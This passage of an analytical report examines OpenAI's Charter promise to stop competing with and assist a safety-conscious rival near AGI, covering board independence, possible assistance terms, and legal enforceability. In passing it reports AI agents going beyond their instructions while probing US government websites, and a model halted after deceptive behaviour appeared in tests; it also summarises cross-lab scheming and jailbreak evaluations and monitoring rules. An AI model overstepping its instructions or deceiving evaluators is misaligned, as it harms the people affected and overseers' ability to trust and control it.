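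The PBC's board can overrule management and has the legal authority to approve a deal with a rival, but it depends on management for information. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires a majority of the board's directors to be independent, but the board decides who counts as independent. Its chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. A director whose firm relies on OpenAI's latest models has a reason to want OpenAI to keep releasing new ones.

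### Whether yielding is a safety issue

The directors' legal duty depends on whether they classify the decision to yield as a safety and security issue. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, but under the memorandum they may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". If yielding would wipe out half of the company's value, the directors would have to weigh that loss under the normal duty but disregard it if they classified the decision as a safety and security issue.

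The wording of the documents gives good grounds for applying the mission-only rule. OpenAI put its promise under the heading "Long-term safety" and gave safety as the reason for it. The restructuring agreements also make the Charter the principles by which the PBC carries out its mission. It would be odd to treat a safety commitment as an ordinary business matter once it became expensive, because that is when the rule is most needed.

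The opposing argument is that "related to the OpenAI enterprise" most naturally refers to the safety of OpenAI's own models and systems. The SSC's authority likewise covers "model development and deployment", which does not include handing staff or computing power to a competitor. Almost any large decision at an AI company, such as how much money to raise or how many chips to buy, also affects how fast the race goes. If that made every such decision a safety issue, the normal balancing duty would hardly ever apply, and the attorneys general would have had little reason to limit the rule to one category. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to other decisions where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

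The stronger argument seems to be that the decision to stop is a safety issue but many of the terms of assistance are not. Halting a training run or a release because a race has become dangerous is a decision about model development, while the price at which OpenAI leases its data centres to the rival looks more like ordinary business. Separating the two also addresses much of the worry that the rule would be too broad, because it would apply only once a qualifying rival was close to AGI, not to every purchase of chips.

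The SSC might be able to settle the matter itself. The mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" that the committee's members take in that capacity. If the SSC formally reviewed whether continuing to compete was safe, the directors would find it hard to claim that the question was commercial. They could still argue that the committee had exceeded its authority. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the SSC's approval right or explained how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which side would win.

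Even a strict mission-only duty would not require the directors to yield, because they could sincerely believe that humanity would be safer if OpenAI built AGI first. The rule keeps shareholders' losses out of the decision, but the directors could still overrate their own company.

### The Foundation and its safety committee

The Foundation's board controls appointments to the PBC's board, so it could install directors willing to yield. The PBC also needs the Foundation board's written approval to sell its material assets, a requirement that could cover a large transfer to a rival. In addition, the PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, technology and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The board could use this power to commission a study of whether a rival qualified.

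The two boards consist of nearly the same people. For most of the first year after the restructuring, Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. A majority of the full 11-member board is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need four votes from people who also owe duties to the PBC.

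Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but can't remove it. If the Foundation's directors voted that OpenAI should yield, nine of them would then have to carry out that decision as PBC directors, even though it might be disastrous for the company's shareholders. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

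The Foundation also has money at stake. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it holds a warrant (a right to additional shares) that pays out if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. Yielding to a rival would probably make the warrant worthless and reduce the money available for the Foundation's grants. A director could argue, with some truth, that this would harm the mission.

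The SSC's leadership has the fewest commercial ties, and its safety powers are the clearest. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and has what the California memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. It can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security issues.

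The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested model delays. Kolter said its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and reported no pushback. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and a company might accept a short delay without complaint and still fight an order to stop competing.

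The committee's record on the Hugging Face attack is less reassuring. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures that led to the attack, although OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

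OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block the company's models, which would achieve part of what "stop competing" requires, but it has no evident power to order OpenAI to lend a rival researchers or computing power. The committee could therefore take OpenAI out of the race without getting the leading project any help.

### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are independent of OpenAI's investors. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Senior staff of OpenAI's public benefit corporation must be available to meet California's attorney general quarterly, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. At these meetings, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had considered yielding, but would learn little about a rival's unreleased models.

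State attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, but they would supervise the decision to assist a rival, not make it. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, and during that period the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A merger with a rival would probably require this notice, but an agreement to lend the rival 200 researchers might not, even if it helped the rival more.

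An elected attorney general might hesitate to press OpenAI to yield to a project in another state or country. California's memorandum refers to the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in the state and to its annual economic impact of more than a billion dollars. The concern would be weaker if the rival were Anthropic, which is also based in San Francisco.

### The Microsoft agreement's expert panel

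OpenAI has accepted outside judgement about AGI once before. Its agreements with Microsoft originally let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, because a declaration could reduce Microsoft's commercial rights (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. OpenAI announced that revenue sharing between the companies would last until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

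The arrangement lasted six months in practice. On 27 February 2026 the companies said jointly that the process for determining AGI was unchanged, according to statements Willison collected. On 27 April they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst of the company, concluded that the AGI condition was gone, and heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* also reported its removal. No payment or licence depended on the panel's verdict any longer, so the companies did not need to abolish the panel explicitly.

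The precedent is useful but limited. When a powerful partner had billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI gave up its sole right to judge, and the panel was no longer needed once the two sides agreed on a simpler deal. No partner has a comparable financial reason to insist on a panel for the promise to yield.

Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon, so the panel could reasonably wait for a declaration and then check it. The promise to yield carries the opposite risk, that OpenAI will never admit that a rival qualifies, and a panel that had to wait for OpenAI to ask would probably never meet. A panel judging rivals would also need evidence from a company that had not signed the agreement. The Microsoft panel did not have this problem because OpenAI would have been proving its own claim.

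### Steps for a workable decision

No existing body has the independence, the information and the authority to make this decision alone. OpenAI could combine several of them, using mostly powers that already exist:

1. The Foundation's board writes the criteria before any particular rival is close. It should turn "safety-conscious" into claims that an assessor can check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach for assessing labs, and its pilot at OpenAI examines claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion".

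2. An outside panel reviews the leading labs on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. Either of the Foundation directors who do not sit on the PBC's board can call an earlier review. OpenAI's management cannot prevent one.

3. The same assessors work inside OpenAI and the rival, with both companies' consent. They report confidential details to the panel but not to the competing company. If a rival refuses, the panel uses public evidence and says how much less certain its conclusion is.

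4. The panel answers separately whether the rival is close to AGI, whether it would get there first, whether it shares the Charter's aims, and whether yielding would be safer than racing. It publishes its answers and its votes, with any redactions marked.

5. If all four answers are yes, the SSC puts OpenAI's next major release on hold while the boards consider the finding. Without a hold, the company could keep racing for as long as its directors kept talking.

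6. The Foundation's board accepts or rejects the finding within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and gives its reasons to the attorneys general. Directors with business ties to OpenAI or the rival do not vote. The board would need more directors like Kolter and Christiano for this to work, because otherwise two people might have to decide for everyone.

7. The PBC's board negotiates the assistance, and the panel checks at each review that the rival still qualifies. A change in the rival's ownership, or a serious safety failure that it tried to conceal, would prompt an immediate review.

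OpenAI could rehearse the first four steps now, with Anthropic as the test case, without committing to yield. A rehearsal would show what evidence Anthropic is willing to share and whether the panel's members can agree on what the criteria mean.

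## What stopping and assisting would require in practice

Once OpenAI accepted that a rival qualified, it would have to turn "stop competing" and "start assisting" into instructions for its staff. The Charter leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked the company to describe, in its first annual report on its mission, what it had done to prepare.

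### How far OpenAI would have to stop

The mildest step would be for OpenAI to continue doing research and releasing models, but not train any model with more computing power than it had already used for one. Outsiders could check this fairly easily, because big training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power, so OpenAI might still overtake a leading project that had slowed down to run tests.

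OpenAI could also stop releasing new frontier models (its most capable ones). The leading project would face less commercial pressure, because its customers would have no new OpenAI model to switch to. Stopping releases would do little about the race to AGI, though, if OpenAI kept improving its models in private. It could even make the people running the leading project more anxious, since they could no longer judge OpenAI's progress from its releases.

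A more drastic step would be to end competing research, meaning any work intended to make models more capable. This is hard to separate from safety research. For instance, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models as part of the company's alignment work. A reward model scores an AI's answers during training, and one that is better at detecting unsafe behaviour may also be better at detecting wrong answers. The two labs would probably need a list of projects that could continue, because a general ban on capabilities research would leave too much to argue about.

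At the far end, OpenAI could withdraw its products. It would switch off ChatGPT and cut off the businesses that build on its models.

The clause is meant to give the leader time for safety precautions, so OpenAI would have to give up the larger training runs and competing research that could let it overtake the leader. It would also have to hold back any finished but unreleased model, because a launch could push the leader to launch something in response. The leader would have to be able to see all this, because it would hurry just as much as before if OpenAI stopped in secret.

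OpenAI's reason for the promise does not require it to withdraw existing products. A model already on sale will not beat the leader to AGI, and the income from it could pay for the assistance. The argument against continued sales is that "stop competing with" most naturally includes competing for customers, and that a leader losing sales might still rush out a release. Existing models can also help with AI research. On balance, OpenAI could probably keep selling them if it froze their capabilities and stopped using them to build successors. Customers would gradually leave anyway as the leading project's models improved.

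Stopping would also leave OpenAI with researchers and chips it no longer needed. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of the researchers could soon join a third lab. Cloud companies could also rent the chips to that lab. A lab that stopped and did nothing else might therefore strengthen the competitor just behind the leader. The Charter doesn't mention this reason to assist.

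### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training, which gives an idea of how disruptive the mildest kind of stopping is. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

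OpenAI began the second pause on 25 September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

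OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but gave no total. Some partial figures exist:

- Outside experts thought that investigating the July attack had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.
- OpenAI put the cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.
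- Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026), a weaker source, estimated that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day on reviewing agents it had already deployed.

These are costs of investigation and monitoring, so they would arise even without a pause. They are also small for a company of this size. A year of reviews at $500,000 a day would cost about $183 million, less than 1% of the value of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras.

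OpenAI could have lost far more by falling behind Anthropic. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. The gap didn't last, and by 2 September Anthropic had paused some training too (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and in November one of its newer models ranked second in the world.

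The pauses therefore seem to have done little harm to OpenAI's position, but they are a poor guide to how much yielding would harm a lab. OpenAI kept selling its products and working on new ones, and during the first pause it continued smaller training runs. The two pauses lasted about six weeks in all, while the Charter's example has a two-year horizon. OpenAI also expected to start again each time, whereas a lab that had yielded would have no next model. Auton AI News reported that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra around the beginning of October after finding deceptive behaviour in tests, and by November it had GPT-6.2 Astra to offer instead.

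OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to build "tools for coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". Labs might need such tools because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, everyone in a prisoner's dilemma would be better off cooperating, but each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. OpenAI's promise accepts in advance that OpenAI will lose ground, so it would resolve only OpenAI's side of the dilemma. The leading project would have one fewer competitor and could still go as fast as it liked.

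### Kinds of assistance

OpenAI could offer anything from a few research papers to the whole company. OpenAI and the leading project would both have to agree to any kind of help, and most kinds would also need someone else's agreement.

| Assistance | What OpenAI would transfer | Who else must consent | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Methods, test results and reports of incidents | Usually nobody | Some methods also make models more capable |
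| Evaluation staff | Testers, on loan | The testers | They learn the leader's secrets |
| Computing capacity | Time on chips, or whole data centres | Cloud companies and other owners of the hardware | The leader's models sit on a competitor's machines; large speed-up if the leader trains on them |
| Data | Training data, users' conversations, records of misuse | Often users and copyright holders | Breaches of privacy; some speed-up |
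| Model weights | Copies of OpenAI's models | Partners with rights to the models, and perhaps the Foundation's board | Thieves have a second place to steal them from |
| Engineers | People who design and run training | Each engineer | They know both labs' secrets; large speed-up |
| Money | Cash or loans | Possibly investors and lenders | The leader can spend it on a bigger training run |
| Full merger | Everything | Shareholders, the Foundation's board and regulators | One organisation controls both labs' technology; very hard to undo |

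Model weights would probably be one of the least useful things for OpenAI to hand over, because the leading project is by assumption ahead and already has models at least as good. OpenAI's models could still help as monitors, since a model from another developer may not share the leader's blind spots, but the leading project could use them through an ordinary online connection without receiving the weights.

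Engineers would be much more valuable, but OpenAI cannot transfer people without their agreement. Some joined because they wanted OpenAI to reach AGI first, and others left competitors to work there. Engineers who don't want to help the leading project can resign, so if OpenAI promised to supply 200 engineers, it could only commit to asking them.

A merger would remove the need to check that OpenAI had stopped, because OpenAI would no longer be a separate lab. That is also the main drawback, because OpenAI could hardly undo the merger if the leading project later turned out to be reckless, whereas it could still recall testers and chips.

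### Whether help would bring AGI sooner

OpenAI wanted its promise to create time for safety work, but assisting a rival could reduce that time by speeding up development. Competition authorities count faster launches as an advantage of cooperation, while someone worried about AGI could see them as a danger. Felstead quotes a European regulation that lists "a quicker launch" of products as a benefit of joint research, and older American guidelines according to which collaboration can bring products to market faster.

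Even if the help were limited to safety work, as OpenAI's own 2023 paraphrase of the clause suggested, it could free up the leading project's resources for capabilities work. Felstead describes a limit of this kind, in which labs give each other access to computing power for safety-related work. Suppose the leading project has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 20 of them for safety, and OpenAI lends it another 20 for safety only. The leader could keep to that condition and still move its own 20 units to capabilities. Capabilities would then have 100 units instead of 80, a 25% increase, while safety would still have 20.

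To prevent this, the leading project would have to promise to maintain its own safety spending. The loan would then double its safety capacity to 40 units and leave 80 for capabilities.

Help that speeds up capabilities work can still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety work more. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to build AGI and 36 months to finish its safety work. Without help, it will have done 24/36, or 67%, of the safety work when it builds AGI. If assistance makes safety work *a* times as fast and capabilities work *b* times as fast, the share becomes (*a*/*b*) × 67%, up to a maximum of 100%.

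- With help that only doubles the speed of safety work, the leader finishes it in 18 months, six months before AGI.
- With help that only makes capabilities work 1.5 times as fast, AGI arrives after 16 months, with 44% of the safety work done.
- With both, AGI still arrives after 16 months, but with 89% of the safety work done.

So by this measure, help does good whenever it speeds up safety more than capabilities. But the measure leaves out safety work that can't begin until a model is nearly finished, such as observing its behavior over several months, which doubling the number of testers won't do in half the time. It also leaves out the time the outside world needs to prepare. After the July attack, Altman said on a podcast that AI developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Governments and companies have less time to prepare in 16 months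 than in 24, however well the leader has tested its model.

Both points suggest that the leader would have to agree to wait, and that lending it people and chips would not be enough.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have managed so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried the mildest form of assistance. In June and July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests.

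OpenAI's tests covered four areas, and neither company's models came out ahead in all of them.

| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Following the right instructions when the developer's and the user's conflict | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safety training) | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors |
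| Scheming, or deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic's results were also mixed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary, reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, especially by cooperating with harmful requests. Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model.

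OpenAI warned against treating the results as a fair contest, because it knew its own models better and had written some of the prompts to exploit those models' weaknesses. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected its automatic grader's mistakes. Still, OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and learned from some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing.

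The exercise shows that rivals can usefully check each other's work. It required little of either company. Neither transferred staff, chips or weights to the other, and neither delayed a release. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had already replaced the models Anthropic tested with GPT-5, which it launched in early August.

A more formal version ran into difficulty. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had negotiated over testing each other's models again. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the agreement would have been legally binding, and the companies' lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

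OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests three obstacles but gives no evidence that any of them ended the talks. Testing could expose trade secrets. A tester could also use the other lab's answers to train a cheaper imitation of its model (distillation). And if a lab released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger, there would be written proof that it knew about the danger.

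The first two obstacles don't fit the reported terms very well, because any paying customer could already question the same models. Legal liability is more plausible, but the companies had published each other's faults in 2025 without apparent trouble. Unlike the 2025 exchange, the new agreement would be binding. The companies may have been willing to test each other as long as either could withdraw.

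Cooperation continued, and in mid-September OpenAI was working on safety measures with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But a stop-and-assist agreement would have to be binding, cover unreleased models, and require one side to give up its main business. OpenAI and Anthropic could not complete even a contract without the last two requirements.

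### An illustrative term sheet

A term sheet is a short list of the main points two parties agree on before their lawyers write a contract. The one below is invented, and its numbers are only examples. It assumes that antitrust law and OpenAI's commercial partners would allow the deal.

| Term | Illustrative provision |
|---|---|
| Stopping | OpenAI ends capabilities research, starts no training run larger than its largest so far and releases no new frontier models. It may keep selling existing models and fixing faults in them. |
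| Assisting | OpenAI lends 150 volunteers from its safety and evaluation teams, and computing capacity equal to 20% of the leading project's own. It provides no weights, capabilities engineers or money. |
| Spare capacity | OpenAI does not let any other lab use its remaining chips for frontier training. |
| Duration | The agreement lasts 24 months and then continues unless either side gives six months' notice. OpenAI renews its assistance every six months. |
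| Verification | An outside assessor works inside both labs and inspects records of all large computing jobs. It tells each lab only whether the other is complying. |
| The leading project's duties | It maintains its own safety spending, tests each new frontier model for at least four months before release or wide internal use, and pauses a run if it cannot quickly rule out a serious alarm. |
| Ending the deal | OpenAI may leave if the leading project conceals a serious safety failure, changes owner or leaves a breach uncorrected for 30 days. Either side may leave if a third lab gets closer to AGI. |
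| Benefits | The leading project pays out 10% of its profits from AGI, half to OpenAI's shareholders and half to a public fund that neither lab controls. |

The leading project's duties are the most important part, but OpenAI would be in a weak position to demand them. It has already publicly promised to stop competing, so the leading project could refuse every condition and wait for OpenAI to keep its promise. OpenAI could still bargain over its assistance, because the Charter leaves the form of that assistance open. In this version, OpenAI would therefore lend staff and chips for six months at a time, and a leading project that skipped its tests would lose the staff and chips at the next renewal.

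The labs could copy a rule for alarms that OpenAI adopted in August 2026. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Both a fixed term and automatic renewal would cause problems. The leading project may well not have AGI after two years, so the agreement needs a way to continue. A fixed end date would also recreate the race, since the leader would hurry to finish before OpenAI resumed competing. Automatic renewal would avoid that, but OpenAI's threat to leave would weaken with every month it did no research. At the recent pace of progress on the Remote Labor Index, a lab that had stopped research for a year would pose no competitive threat if it returned.

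OpenAI's side of the bargain is easier to verify than the leader's. An assessor can see whether OpenAI is running a huge training job, but needs much more access to judge whether the leader's four months of testing were thorough. Small research projects would be the hardest to police at OpenAI, because a few people with a modest number of chips could keep working on better training methods and call it safety research.

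Sharing the profits would partly compensate OpenAI's shareholders, but it would also give them a reason to want AGI sold as early as possible. A fixed payment would avoid this, though it would be worth far less to them if AGI proved enormously profitable. The labs could instead restrict the 10% to profits from models that had passed the agreed tests, so that nobody at OpenAI would gain from a release that skipped the tests.

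## Whether the promise binds OpenAI legally

Any such agreement depends on OpenAI's willingness to sign it. If a qualifying rival came close to AGI and OpenAI kept competing, someone would have to persuade a court that the promise was more than a statement of intent. Most legal routes are a poor fit for the clause, and the better ones go through the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

### Contract and reliance

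For a contract to exist, each side must give or promise something in return for what it gets. OpenAI published its Charter and asked for nothing back, so no rival can claim to have given anything for the promise. The Charter also leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which weakens a rival's case further because courts generally won't enforce an agreement to agree.

Delaware courts will enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith if it is part of a binding contract. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore fix much of this problem by signing a short contract now, in which each promises to negotiate in good faith if the other comes close to AGI first. Each company would make its promise in return for the other's, which would supply the exchange that OpenAI's current promise lacks.

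Under promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the clause might make this claim, and so might a donor. They would have to show that they relied on this particular promise, rather than on OpenAI's general reputation for caution, and that breaking it harmed them. Even then, a judge would be more likely to award the engineer some lost salary than to order OpenAI to stop competing. A rival would have a better claim if it had acted on the promise, for example by delaying a release because it expected OpenAI to stand aside.

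Donors face a further obstacle because a state attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose. The tax law scholar Luís Calderón Gómez told Fortune (2024) that people who give to a charity "don't have a lot of recourse to later sue". Musk, OpenAI's best-known early donor, reached trial, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

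### Charity law

The OpenAI Foundation is still a charity, and its directors owe duties to its mission. The attorneys general can sue them for neglecting it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, saw these duties as a means of enforcement that would outlast the restructuring.

The clause matters here as evidence of what the mission requires. In *An Open Letter* (April 2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign cited the Charter to show that OpenAI's competitive and financial goals rank below its charitable purpose. OpenAI would have trouble dismissing the Charter as irrelevant, because it cited the Charter as the source of its mission when it defended its restructuring plans in a letter to California's attorney general that May (OpenAI, 2025).

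But evidence of a purpose is weaker than a specific duty. It would not stop directors from continuing to compete if they sincerely believed humanity was safer with OpenAI in the lead.

Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, says in the 2025 podcast interview *Emergency pod* that a judge who thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. That would be unusual, and the party would have to argue from the same vague wording.

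### The company's own founding documents

The Charter used to have some contractual force inside OpenAI. A May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain quoted the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company. The agreement put the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors in that company had agreed to this ranking in advance.

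The PBC that replaced it has a certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. The certificate contains the mission and the rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions, but not the promise to stop competing and assist. Not For Private Gain pointed this out in November 2025 and argued that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally.

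The same statement includes a table that marks the commitment "Yes" under both the old and new structures. The restructuring weakened the clause more than the table suggests, because the Charter's principles no longer come before profit in most of the company's decisions.

Adding the clause to the certificate would make it much harder to remove. If OpenAI put it in the article that states the PBC's public benefit, any amendment would need the Foundation's written approval. But the clause would still be vague, and few people could enforce it. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance its public benefit properly, but generally only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The directors owe no such duty to the public or to a rival lab. Most shareholders would have little reason to sue to make OpenAI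 stop competing and help a rival, so the most likely plaintiff would be the Foundation, whose board is nearly the same as the PBC's.

### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

Before the restructuring, California and Delaware each obtained a commitment about the Charter. In its one sentence on the Charter, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the PBC "will publish" the document, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection, and the state's Department of Justice summarised the condition as "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission.

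Not For Private Gain says both states required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter. California's memorandum doesn't use that word, and the difference could decide a case. OpenAI could argue that its only duty is to publish a document, and that the rest of the memorandum's sentence explains what the document is. The wording gives this argument some support because it closely follows the first line of OpenAI's Charter page, where the company says the Charter "describes the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission".

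An attorney general could reply that "will use" is a statement about future conduct. The phrase appears in a list that begins "It is therefore agreed", and OpenAI vouched that everything in the list was true and accurate in all material respects. Two states that spent a year or more negotiating over OpenAI's future would also be unlikely to settle for having the Charter posted on a website. The attorney general's reading seems better, though not by a wide margin. Even Not For Private Gain uses the narrower reading at times. The compliance table in its September 2026 update gives the requirement as "The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter" and marks OpenAI compliant because the Charter is on OpenAI's website.

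The best evidence that the regulators wanted more is a remark by a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office, who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "important to us" and "one of the key concessions that we got" (article of 30 October 2025, quoted in Not For Private Gain). The remark helps show what Delaware thought it had won, but it was about the Charter as a whole, not the promise to yield. The lawyer also did not speak for California, whose memorandum excludes any understanding not written in it.

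Neither side can end California's memorandum without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help would probably have no right to sue under it.

The memorandum gives the text of the Charter much weaker protection. It lists six actions for which the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval, and four for which the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice. Rewriting the Charter is on neither list. The notice list includes changes to "the PBC Delaware charter", but this means the certificate of incorporation.

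Whether OpenAI could delete the clause depends on what the memorandum means by the Charter "as published at" a particular web address. If it means the text as it stood in October 2025, deleting the clause would be a breach. If it means whatever the page currently contains, OpenAI could rewrite the promise and still comply. The first meaning makes more sense of the agreement, because OpenAI's concession would mean little if OpenAI could edit it at will. A sentence requiring the attorney general's consent to any change would have settled the matter.

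### What an attorney general could compel

An attorney general could get a good deal of information out of OpenAI, but would struggle to make it yield.

| Demand | Legal basis | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Charter public | The memorandum's duty to publish it | Strong, because anyone can check |
| Explain how OpenAI regards the clause | Regular meetings, for which OpenAI must supply timely information on progress towards its mission | Strong, though the answers may stay private |
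| Have the Foundation's board consider whether a rival qualifies | The directors' duties of care and loyalty to the mission | Fair, if the board had ignored serious evidence |
| Stop competing | Those duties, plus the principles the PBC "will use" | Poor, unless the board had already found that a rival qualified |
| Assist the rival | The same | Very poor, because the rival must agree and the Charter contains no terms |

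The word "might" qualifies only the Charter's example of a trigger, so it weakens the promise less than it first appears to. OpenAI couldn't defend itself with a forecast giving the rival a 49% chance of success, because the Charter never made 50% the test. An attorney general would still have to prove that the rival met every condition, and OpenAI could find experts to dispute each one.

The bigger difficulty is the remedy. A court order has to specify fairly exactly what a company must not do, since the company can be penalized for breaking it. An order to "stop competing with Anthropic" would leave unclear whether OpenAI could go on selling ChatGPT or training small models. The judge would have to write the detailed terms that OpenAI left for later, and judges are reluctant to do that because it would draw them into running the company.

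Courts are reluctant to overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith. They defer less when directors have conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain describes a majority of the members of both boards as entangled with OpenAI's business, and an attorney general could cite those ties to ask a court for closer scrutiny.

If the Foundation's minutes recorded that Anthropic met every condition, and that the directors refused to act because yielding would ruin OpenAI's share price, an attorney general would have a strong case that they had neglected the mission. A judge could order the directors to decide again without the conflicted members. The case would probably fail if the minutes instead recorded three conflicting forecasts and a careful debate. The clause would be hardest to enforce if the board never discussed it, because there would be no minutes to use as evidence.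 The attorney general could write to ask whether the board had considered the question, which would at least make its silence harder to defend.

The attorneys general also have some leverage outside the text. Obsolete notes that their decision not to oppose the restructuring expressly relied on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and that they kept the right to go to court. A serious breach would in theory let them reopen the whole restructuring, but they would be unlikely to try to unwind a company of this size over one sentence. A smaller threat, such as suing for a declaration that the Charter still applies, would be more believable.

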